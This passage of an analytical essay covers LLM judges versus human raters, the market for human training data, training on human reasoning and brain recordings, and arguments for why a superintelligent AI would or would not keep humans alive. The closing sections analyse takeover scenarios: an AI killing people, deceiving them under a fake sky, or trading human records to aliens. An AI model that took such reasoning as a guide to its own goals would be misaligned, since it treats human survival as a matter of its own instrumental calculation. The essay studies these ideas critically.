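The first row has checkable requirements, and there the models came close to the human level. In the others, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but much less with the people. (Mukherjee and colleagues count made-up content as a subjective question. That is debatable, although the people disagreed about it as much as they did about language.)

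Adding more models doesn't fix this. If every pair of models has correlation *r_j* and every model has correlation *r_h* with a person, the average of *m* models has a correlation with that person of

$$\frac{r_h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)r_j}}$$

For acceptable language, this rises from 0.21 with one model to 0.30 with five, and it can never exceed 0.35. One person's score reaches 0.36, slightly above that limit, and the average of five people's scores would reach 0.51. The models share a standard of their own, which averaging makes clearer.

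The same figures help explain some of the optimistic results. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each model with the average of three people, its correlation on the first question rose from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. The correlation rose without any improvement in the models because an average is a less noisy target than one person. A fair test therefore has to compare individual people with the same target. This doesn't prove that the earlier studies used different targets for models and people, but it is a reason to check.

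On a second set of questions, about health, training three models on human labels made them use more of the scoring scale but raised their correlation with human scores only from 0.08 to 0.13. The best result was 0.18, from one trained model that also saw examples with human scores. These languages are scarcer in training text than English, so the results probably overstate the problem for English speakers. They give some evidence of how judges perform for people who are poorly represented in the training text, but they don't cover minority opinions within a language.

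Model judges also agree with experts more often on checkable questions than on subjective ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research plans in each of 100 cases. Individual model judges matched the experts' majority 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. Overall, Claude 4 Sonnet matched the majority half the time.

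Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, traced part of such disagreement to what each judge considers important. They had 21 models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the qualities. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, though all found the second more specific and nearly all found the first more insightful. Seven people who rated a small set of cases showed the same pattern. Agreement was much lower on some important qualities, including factual accuracy, at 64%.

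Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's judgements on the separate qualities and used reference labels to learn new weights for them. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and in the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains flattened after 128 to 256. Some of the reference labels came from AI systems or benchmarks, so these figures don't only measure agreement with people. Still, they suggest that a judge may need only a few hundred labels from a group to learn roughly how that group weighs one quality against another. Labels from other judges can't replace the group's, because those judges have their own weights.

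### What laboratories buy

AI companies are buying more human judgement than ever, although most of it now comes from professionals. In early 2026 Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits them, was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at up to $100 an hour. These figures are from Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and described by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, or about $2.3 million a day.

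In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised another $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms.

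Some of the money buys worked examples and graded answers, and some buys whole task environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint in which a model can practise making slides. The supplier would then hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric or grade sample presentations. For programming, suppliers buy companies' code archives, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. Trainers give a model the faulty code and check whether it can fix the bug.

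Companies also record people at work. In April 2026 Meta began capturing mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from US employees' computers, according to memos described in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. Meta wanted to teach agents tasks they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, also wanted agents to notice when employees stepped in to correct them. Employees protested, and in June Meta paused the programme after a security flaw exposed the recordings to its whole staff. Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* quotes a vice president who said the company had gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value, so Meta apparently began collecting the recordings before it knew what they were worth.

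Companies spend this money because they expect the next batch of data to be worth more than it costs, which is good evidence that fresh human data has a positive marginal value at today's prices. But the totals overstate that value. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that no final model uses. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights to a product, and the extra money buys an advantage over rivals rather than more information.

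The spending is much weaker evidence that the need will last. Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve, but he sells that knowledge. According to ChinaTalk, the value of any one product falls as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a model make good slides, or even the practice environment, without paying a supplier. Both claims can be true, because old datasets can lose their value while suppliers move on to tasks that earlier models couldn't attempt. Total spending would then keep rising until models can learn new tasks without experts.

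Much of this money also goes to questions on which people are the best judges so far but may not remain so. For example, a model could learn to find a software bug from tests alone. Foody says Mercor's work also covers each company's own policies and standard of quality, which the people in that company set and can change. The published revenue figures don't separate these two kinds of work.

### Could a good model of people replace asking them?

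The better a system predicts people's answers, the less it learns by asking, so a good enough model of people might seem to make asking pointless. Researchers are already working on part of such a model. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, is about simulating individual people's judgements from examples of judgements they have made.

Even a perfect simulation would start to go out of date as soon as someone finished it. Take one that correctly predicts all of a person's choices between two options, and let a share *d* of those preferences reverse each year, independently of earlier reversals. After *t* years, it gets this share right:

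$$a(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(1-2d)^t\right]$$

| Preferences that reverse each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% | 80% | 67% | 56% |

Guessing would get 50%. The true rate surely varies, since slang and fashion change quickly, while the dislike of pain hardly changes. The studies of model judges compare them with people at a single point in time, so they can't supply a value for *d*. A better simulation might also predict how tastes will change as people age or tire of a style. It would have more trouble predicting reactions to things nobody has invented yet, and someone would have to check those predictions too.

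An outdated simulation can still look reliable because it gives the same answers each time and its answers match those of other models trained on the same old data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a case in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, argue that researchers who test a model on benchmarks beforehand must still validate its measurements afterwards. Validating measurements of people's current preferences requires fresh human data, from asking people or watching what they do.

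The amount needed can be small. If a simulation is right with probability *p* and someone checks it against *n* randomly chosen fresh answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A sample of 400 answers is enough to notice accuracy falling from 80% to 70%, since the standard error at 80% is two percentage points. The sample needed is almost the same size for a town as for eight billion people. Small groups need their own samples, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would supply only about four of the 400 answers. Checking a thousand such groups separately would take 400,000 answers, which a tiny fraction of humanity could supply. Serving one particular person well requires answers from that person.

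All of this matters only to a system whose goal includes how people react. A system that aims to satisfy living people needs to keep checking whether they are satisfied. But a system that aims only for a high score from a reward model fixed in 2026 would gain nothing by learning that people had since changed their minds, even though that reward model was built from a record of human preferences.

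## Recordings of human reasoning and brain activity as training data

When people rate answers or publish papers, they record a conclusion and leave out most of the thinking that led to it. A mathematician may spend a month on a two-page proof and leave out every approach that failed. If the missing steps are more useful for training a model than the finished text, then living people's thinking is a large source of training data that nobody has collected.

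### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. A person who reads a paper carefully fills in the missing background and steps, which may be one reason people learn from far less text than models do. Ruan and colleagues had a model fill in this missing material too.

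Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read web pages about mathematics in passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, it wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led the writer there from the previous one. When a page told readers to centre their data before a statistical analysis, for example, GPT-4o-mini explained what goes wrong if they don't. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages and these thoughts together, with markers separating the two. Placing the thought before its passage half the time taught TinyLlama to think before writing, and placing it after the passage the rest of the time taught it to infer the thought behind the text.

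Each version of TinyLlama trained on 8 billion tokens. Most versions had only 480 million tokens of human text, so that text was repeated or supplemented with synthetic text. The table gives their scores on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school problems).

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Nearly 17 times as much human text, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
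| The pages rephrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The rephrased pages are a useful control because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. They account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH over plain repetition. Much of the benefit may come from a strong model's knowledge of mathematics, and the remaining six points from tying each thought to a passage. Kim and colleagues had the same concern about the explanations they inserted into web pages.

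A second experiment relied less on the stronger model. After a warm-up on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, TinyLlama wrote four candidate thoughts of its own for each passage. If *X* is the passage and *Z* a thought, the system chose among the candidates with probabilities proportional to

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

Here *p(Z)* is how plausible the thought was before the passage appeared, *p(X|Z)* is how well it predicts the passage, and *q(Z|X)* is how likely the model is to propose it after seeing the passage. Suppose two thoughts have the same *p(Z)* and *q(Z|X)*, but the passage has a probability of 50% after one and 10% after the other. The system picks the better predictor five times out of six. Ruan and colleagues trained a new copy of the model on the chosen thoughts, had it write the next set, and repeated this. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds without any new pages.

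The human text serves as a check on the thoughts here, because a good thought makes the real next passage easier to predict. This makes stored text more valuable and weakens the case for recording people as they think. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains from adding model-written thoughts to text in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens.

The source can also be a machine. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used expert systems such as game engines, which choose excellent moves without explaining them. A language model proposed reasons for each move, and the researchers kept the reasons that made the model more likely to arrive at that move on its own. In one comparison, this brought the model five times closer to the expert system than the best rival method did.

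Ruan and colleagues didn't have the writers' real thoughts, so they used thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini. Their results show that plausible thoughts help, but not whether real ones would help more.

### Steps written by people and steps found by models

Developers used to get reasoning steps from people. GSM8K and MATH each supplied about 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps in model-written solutions. According to *Nothing from Something* (2026), OpenAI probably built on this work for its first reasoning model. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) notes that human-written reasoning is expensive, differs from what the model would write itself, and offers no clear way to get a model to solve problems that the annotators can't.

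*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human-written reasoning examples. The base model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format. DeepSeek didn't use a second model to grade the steps, because of the risk of reward hacking. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

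R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand worked examples. The reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero, and people contributed mainly the style. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Graduate-level science |
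|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 75.8% |
| R1 after the starting set | 59.0% | 71.7% | 66.1% |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 83.3% | 71.5% |

The starting set made the model better than R1-Zero at following instructions but worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline in mathematics to the small number of examples. Further training made up the loss on AIME but not on the science test.

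R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model reasoning as training data, using the same 50 problems. The volunteers, all former competition mathematicians, wrote out their thinking in detail. The researchers then had these solutions revised three times, first to add labelled phases such as "But wait...", then to add simpler cases, and finally to put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, got between 3.9% and 5.5% of 256 competition problems right after training on each version. It got 19.3% right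 after training on solutions of similar length from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. QwQ solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked just as well, at 21.2%.

This is a poor result for human-written steps, but the volunteers' solutions weren't recordings of thought. Du and colleagues point out that people usually reconstruct their reasoning after they have found a solution. The volunteers' styles also varied, which may have made the 50 examples harder to learn from.

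Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Shape of Thought* that the form of human solutions is a large part of the problem. They trained two models from Google's Gemma family on solutions to the MATH problems. A larger Gemma model wrote the synthetic solutions and was told to add nothing when it rephrased the human ones.

| Training solutions | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion parameters |
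|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 30% |
| Human, rephrased by a model | 20% | 37% |
| Model, correct answers | 23% | 34% |
| Model, wrong answers | 19% | 32% |

For the larger model, the best training data was human reasoning in a model's wording. At the start of training, the original human solutions were much harder for the small model to predict than the synthetic ones, with a loss of 0.86 compared with 0.57. Correctness still mattered, as the small model's accuracy fell to 8% when every solution was badly flawed throughout.

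Text from another machine can also be a poor fit for the model being trained. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned more from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model. Training data can also be good without making sense to people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on R1's reasoning worked best for three of four models, though people rated it the least interpretable of the four kinds of reasoning they saw.

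When a task always calls for the same pattern of reasoning, a few human examples may be enough. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a model that was given the pattern wrote explanations for two such tasks. Training on these explanations worked about as well as training on ten times as many written by humans.

### Human solutions to problems a model can't solve

Reinforcement learning can't use a problem that the model always gets wrong. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether human solutions could help with such problems. They collected 417 old AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all 32 attempts and paired them with solutions from a public wiki.

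Training directly on the human solutions made the model worse. Mendes and colleagues explain that experts skip steps that human readers can fill in, so the model learns to skip them too. Giving the model only the final answers and asking it to explain them also made it worse, as did ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

Their own method starts with a frozen copy of the model that can see the expert's solution and expands it into detailed steps. A second copy sees only the intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next without justification. Training then adjusts the model *M* to reduce

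$$\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{results}})$$

at each token, where γ is between 0 and 1. This moves the model towards the copy that saw the whole solution and away from the one that takes shortcuts.

With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the share of problems that models solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%. It also worked with 669 olympiad problems that ask for proofs, which a program can't check by comparing final answers. Reasoning models trained on these proofs did about as well as before with half as many tokens.

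This is the best evidence here that human steps can add something to a model's own search, because the answers alone weren't enough. *POPE* (2026) and *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also use human solutions to guide a model's own attempts instead of having it copy them.

But the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger models can already solve many such problems and could write the solutions instead. When no model can solve a problem, people have to write the solution, and Mendes and colleagues note that an expert solution can then cost more than $1,000. The solutions they used were ordinary published text, so the gain didn't require a record of how anyone had found them.

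### Recording what people choose and think

Psychologists have long recorded people's decisions in experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) used such records to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B. The dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama and existing psychological models did.

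Critics dispute how much Centaur's match with human behaviour shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same answers by different processes, so matching people's answers doesn't show that Centaur thinks as they do. Even if both objections are right, the data can still help models predict people's choices. But a model that learns to predict choices has to learn people's mistakes too, so the data improves its predictions of people, not its ability to solve the tasks.

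Spoken thoughts can help narrow down how a person makes a choice. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 people saying what was going through their minds as they each made 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to explain each person's choices, with and without access to the spoken thoughts. Including the thoughts improved predictions of choices left out of the prompt for 59.7% of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4%, the best program came from a different family than the best one found from choices alone, for example one that weighs up each gamble as a whole before comparing them. Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches using only the choices would disagree, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

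*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected thoughts that people leave out of their messages to chatbots. As they worked on tasks of their own choosing, 1,058 people privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. One person asked for help preparing for a trip without mentioning that they were an anxious, inexperienced traveller. They found the reply generic but didn't tell the chatbot.

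Leading models had difficulty inferring the 10,174 notes from the conversations. Adding the notes to a model's input improved its predictions of what users did by 41.7%, and training on answers rewritten in light of the notes raised an assistant's win rate by 25.6%. These are gains in predicting and serving people, and they are also good evidence that text leaves out something a strong model can't simply fill in.

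Recordings of people thinking aloud are becoming easier to collect and label. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people playing an arithmetic game and automated the transcription and labelling that used to keep these studies small. But speech is an incomplete record of thought. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) notes that people leave well-practised steps unsaid. It also found that models showed nearly every element of reasoning present in its human recordings, although people more often showed awareness of the context and of their own thinking.

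Models imitate beginners less well. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that model-generated versions of students' spoken reasoning were too coherent, wordy and confident. A tutoring system might need recordings of real students to learn how they get confused, but a system that only solves exercises would not.

### Training on brain recordings

A brain scan can capture activity that a person couldn't put into words. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) trained speech models, which take sound as input, to predict functional MRI scans of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. These scans track changes in blood flow, which lag brain activity by several seconds.

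The models improved most on tasks that depend on the meaning of speech and kept their basic speech skills. In two of the three model families, the models' internal activity also came to match new recordings from the brain's language regions more closely. To separate the effect of the brain data from that of extra training, the researchers trained control copies on the audio alone or on brain scans that didn't match the audio.

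Unlike Centaur's gain, this is an improvement in ability. But speech models were weak at handling meaning, and text contains far more information about meaning than a few hours of scans, so the experiment doesn't show that a strong text model would benefit. The people in the scanner were also following a story, so the scans contain little about how someone solves a previously unsolved problem.

### What a recording would have to contain

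The data processing inequality gives a minimum requirement. Let *X* be the published text, *M* everything the model already knows, and *W* the answer to some open question. A reconstructed thought *Z* is a computation on *X* and *M*, perhaps with some random numbers, so

$$I(Z;W\mid X,M)=0$$

Reconstruction, like rewording, adds no information. A real recording *R* adds information only if *I(R;W | X,M)* is above zero, meaning that the person's thoughts contain information about the answer *W* beyond what the text *X* and the model *M* together provide.

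Suppose an AI system gives a new drug even odds of working, and a chemist has a hunch about it that she can't justify. If her hunches are right 70% of the time, a record of this one provides about 0.12 bits of information about whether the drug works. A trial would provide a full bit. If the trial took an afternoon, the system could run it and wouldn't need the hunch. If it took ten years, thousands of recorded hunches could help the system decide which drugs to try first. Human thought is therefore most likely to be useful as training data where checking an answer is slow or expensive and a model can't learn by trial and error.

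A recording of a chemist's reasoning would have to be made before anyone knew the result, because people revise their reasons in hindsight. It would also need to include the options she rejected and how confident she was. Published papers usually leave out both, and the keystrokes and clicks that companies record show what someone did but not why.

Researchers could test whether such recordings are worth collecting by training one copy of a model on them, a second on reconstructed thoughts about the same problems, and a third on recordings matched with the wrong problems. If the first copy did best on new problems, the real thoughts would have added something that reconstruction couldn't. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Even if the recordings did help, a system would need new ones from living people only for problems that the stored recordings don't cover.

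## Arguments that an AI would want human minds as a source of knowledge

Recordings of a chemist's hunches could improve a model even if the model did not want more of them, because developers choose the training data and an algorithm adjusts the parameters. A system that had its own goals and the power to act on them would decide which sources of information to keep. Whether it kept people as a source would depend on its goals as well as on what people know.

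### When an agent has a reason to ask

Decision theory has a standard measure of what a piece of information is worth to an agent. Let *U* be how well things turn out by the agent's own standard, *a* an action it could take, and *x* something it could learn before acting. The value of learning *x* is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first part is what the agent can expect if it learns *x* before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now.

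Suppose an AI cares only about producing electricity and has to pick one of two sites for a solar farm. The hill will certainly produce 100 units. The valley will produce 160 if it stays dry but 20 if it floods, and the AI thinks these are equally likely, so the valley's average is 90. Without more information, the AI picks the hill. A villager knows whether the valley will flood. If she tells the AI, it gets 160 units half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 130, so her answer is worth 30 units.

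She could also tell the AI whether she had eggs for breakfast. If the AI has no idea, her answer contains one bit of information, as much as her answer about the flood. But it is worth nothing to this AI because neither a yes nor a no would change where the farm goes.

An AI might also value knowledge for its own sake, and then the eggs could matter to it. So anyone who claims that an AI would keep people to learn from them has to show either that knowledge of people would improve the AI's decisions, or that the AI would want this knowledge even if it were useless.

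### From Butler's letter to "they will need us"

The idea that machines would look after people because they need human help is older than the computer. In June 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" (in *Canterbury Pieces*) to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler predicted that machines would become the superior race and keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs. He thought they would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones.

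Butler also thought this protection might eventually end, because machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Butler's machines needed human labour. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala looked for other things an AI might need while preparing a survey of responses to AI risk. He had a category called "They Will Need Us" for claims that AI is not very dangerous because it will always need something people have. It contained only two sources, one of them Butler, so he asked for more on an internet forum. One reply passed on a suggestion from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that people would be a kind of backup system, since they would build advanced machines again if all the existing ones failed.

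Sotala wanted arguments that killing people would destroy something irreplaceable, so he excluded the better-known argument that an AI would gain by trading with people. Suppose that in a day an AI can make 100 computer chips or grow 50 tonnes of wheat, while a person can make one chip or grow one tonne. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two chips for every tonne it grows, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells the AI wheat for one and a half chips a tonne, both gain.

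Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give two reasons not to rely on trade with an AI. The first is that the price at which trade is worthwhile may be too low for people to live on. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but after the internal combustion engine arrived, that wage no longer paid for its feed. The second reason is that a powerful enough AI could eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner.

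An argument from knowledge could withstand both objections, but only if it included the stronger claim that living people are the only possible source of something an AI needs to know. Engines could replace horses because engines can also pull things. If the stronger claim were true, no machine could undercut people in this way, and no better partner could replace them.

### People are unpredictable, so an AI must observe them

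An online essay, *AI Needs Us?*, makes this stronger claim directly. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, wants to learn as much as it can.
2. No model smaller than a person or a society can capture it exactly, and the only way to find out everything it will do is to let it happen.
3. Some knowledge is therefore available only to an AI that observes real people.
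4. So the AI would keep people in existence.

The essay supports the second step with Kolmogorov complexity, assuming that the shortest full description of a life may be as long as the life itself. It also draws on chaos theory. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing by the table, and that predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

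Chaotic systems can't be predicted exactly, but their averages are often easy to predict. For example, anyone with climate records can estimate how much rain will fall in a given month next year, even though nobody can forecast the rain on a single afternoon that month. According to the essay, rough models of people would be good enough for routine purposes, but rare events, such as an unexpected invention or a cultural shift, can make those models wrong.

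A reader of the essay objected that the argument also leads to absurd conclusions. The only way to know more digits of π is to keep computing them, so by the same reasoning a superintelligence would build ever larger computers to do that, and could use the atoms in people as material. An AI that had to observe whatever it couldn't predict would also have to keep observing random noise, such as coin tosses. Noise is an even better counterexample because, unlike π, it can't be generated by a short program.

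The author replied that a system can become superintelligent only if it values learning about increasingly complex things, and that it would therefore prefer people to π. But a system could understand something complicated without valuing it, just as a tax lawyer can master a tax code without wanting a longer one. The reply also depends on what "complex" means. If it means hard to compress, noise is more complex than people. If it means rich in structure that a learner can pick up, which is closer to epiplexity, people are far more complex than noise, but the AI would then have a reason to find or build whatever has the most structure. Another reader similarly argued that things designed to be interesting will usually be more interesting than things that merely happen to exist.

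The point about rare events can also support the opposite conclusion. A surprising human invention matters to an AI with other goals mainly because it could disrupt the AI's plans. The AI could reduce that risk by watching people closely, but it could also get rid of them, and then it would no longer need to predict them. Only an AI that wanted to know about people for its own sake would lose anything by doing so.

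The argument therefore applies to very few goals. The AI must value knowledge as an end and consider the exact details of human lives worth knowing. The author defends the first requirement by saying that a superintelligence will already have achieved most of its instrumental goals, which leaves learning as its main incentive. But instrumental goals serve a further goal, which the AI would still have. He adds that knowledge brings power. Some knowledge does, such as whether a valley floods, but an AI seeking power would have no reason to collect the rest.

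### Humanity as evidence about other civilisations

An AI with no interest in knowledge for its own sake could still want to know about aliens. Suppose its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might meet an AI that another civilisation built, and that AI might destroy it. To prepare, it would need to estimate how often civilisations arise, how often they build AI systems, and what those systems want. Humanity would be its only example of a civilisation that built an AI.

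*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses this argument to the AI itself. Alexey Turchin expects any AI trying to improve itself to read what people have written about AI, so he published reasons for it to spare humanity. His main audience is what he calls a Young AI, which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. The message contains about 40 arguments, most of them in the style of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous gain or loss is supposed to settle the decision. Turchin estimates that publishing it raised humanity's chances of survival by something on the order of 1%.

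He suggests that an AI would want to simulate the human past many times to find out how likely its own development was and to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens. The results would also help it predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet. He argues that these simulations could be harder to run if the AI killed everyone early on. He adds that each person holds unique information that might take few resources to store but be almost impossible to reconstruct.

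Simple statistics show how much an AI could learn from studying a single civilisation for longer. Suppose it wants to estimate the average of some trait across all civilisations, such as how readily their AI systems fight, and bases the estimate on ours. Let σ*b*² be the variance between civilisations and σ*w*² the error variance of one observation of ours. After *m* independent observations, the expected squared error is

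$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}$$

If both variances are 1, the error falls from 2 after one observation to 1.01 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 1. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about how unusual our civilisation is, which longer observation doesn't reduce. Simulating civilisations that began differently might reduce it, if the simulations were accurate. Living people could help check their accuracy by showing whether simulated people behave like real ones.

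According to a comment on *AI Needs Us?*, an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but only until it had succeeded. In the discussion after Sotala's request, one critic thought that a single human generation would provide more than enough data. A defender of the argument replied that it could take billions of years to learn everything that people reveal about aliens, which matters because aliens could be a mortal threat. The defender conceded that human history would matter less once an AI had met advanced aliens.

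People would also become worse evidence over time. The AI would want to know how a civilisation behaves until it builds an AI, and how that behaviour shapes the AI it builds. People who grew up under an AI's supervision would no longer be examples of such a civilisation. The best evidence would be records from before the AI took control and the memories of people who lived then. Another commenter has suggested that the AI could avoid this problem by having real people live on real planets without knowing that the distant sky is fake. This would give an AI a reason to keep human minds, but not a reason to tell them the truth.

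Of the four arguments, this one and the next assume the least about an AI's goals. The AI needs only a goal that extends far enough into space or the future for aliens to matter. The defender in the 2012 discussion applied the argument even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms, though he didn't claim it covered every superintelligence, or even 99% of those people are likely to build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of this story. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that keeps records of the people it has killed and later sells a copy to aliens. The aliens might then run digital versions of those people for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible scenario they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI. Turchin also lists information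 about people among the things an AI might trade with aliens. In both cases a good enough record could be sufficient, so the argument gives an AI a stronger reason to store human data than to keep humans alive.

### Uses that nobody has thought of yet

An AI that sees no use for people now might discover one later. This is the first reason for sparing humanity in a 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence. The letter's argument is that the AI should keep its options open, because it will know much more in the future and bringing people back would probably take a lot of resources. Turchin gives a Young AI the same advice, because a more mature version of it might regret an irreversible decision.

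This reason is called option value, and a small calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the AI will find a use for people with probability *p*, the use would be worth *V*, and recreating people after killing them would cost *R*. If it has killed everyone by then, it can either pay *R* to bring people back or give up *V*, and it will choose whichever costs less. Having kept people alive therefore saves it, on average,

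$$p\,\min(V,R)$$

before subtracting the cost of keeping them. With a 1% chance of a use worth 1,000 units and no way to bring people back, the option is worth 10 units. If detailed brain scans and stored DNA reduced the cost of recreating people to 50 units, it would be worth only half a unit.

Both appeals give advice that would weaken their own argument in this way. The open letter asks an AI determined to kill people to first make sure it can bring them back, and Turchin's message asks the AI to kill people reversibly if it must kill them. An AI that took this advice would lower *R*, which would reduce the value of keeping anyone alive as a precaution.

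The probability *p* would also change as the AI learned more, because it would either find a use for people or become more confident that there was none. Its early ignorance might only delay a decision to kill people.

The same reasoning applies to everything else an AI might destroy. A beetle species, a mountain or the exact arrangement of dust on Mars could turn out to be useful. An AI that refused to destroy anything with option value could hardly build anything, and by waiting it would permanently lose other resources, such as the starlight it didn't collect. The argument favors preserving people in particular only if the option of using them is worth more than the best alternative use of the same resources.

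Turchin replies that killing people is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later. He also calculates that people would take up a tiny share of the matter available to an advanced AI, and argues that even a small chance of finding a use for them should therefore be enough reason to spare them. But he gives no calculation to support his estimate that people's usefulness is worth 1% of the value of all the resources available to the AI. His reply therefore depends mostly on the claim that keeping people would take few resources.

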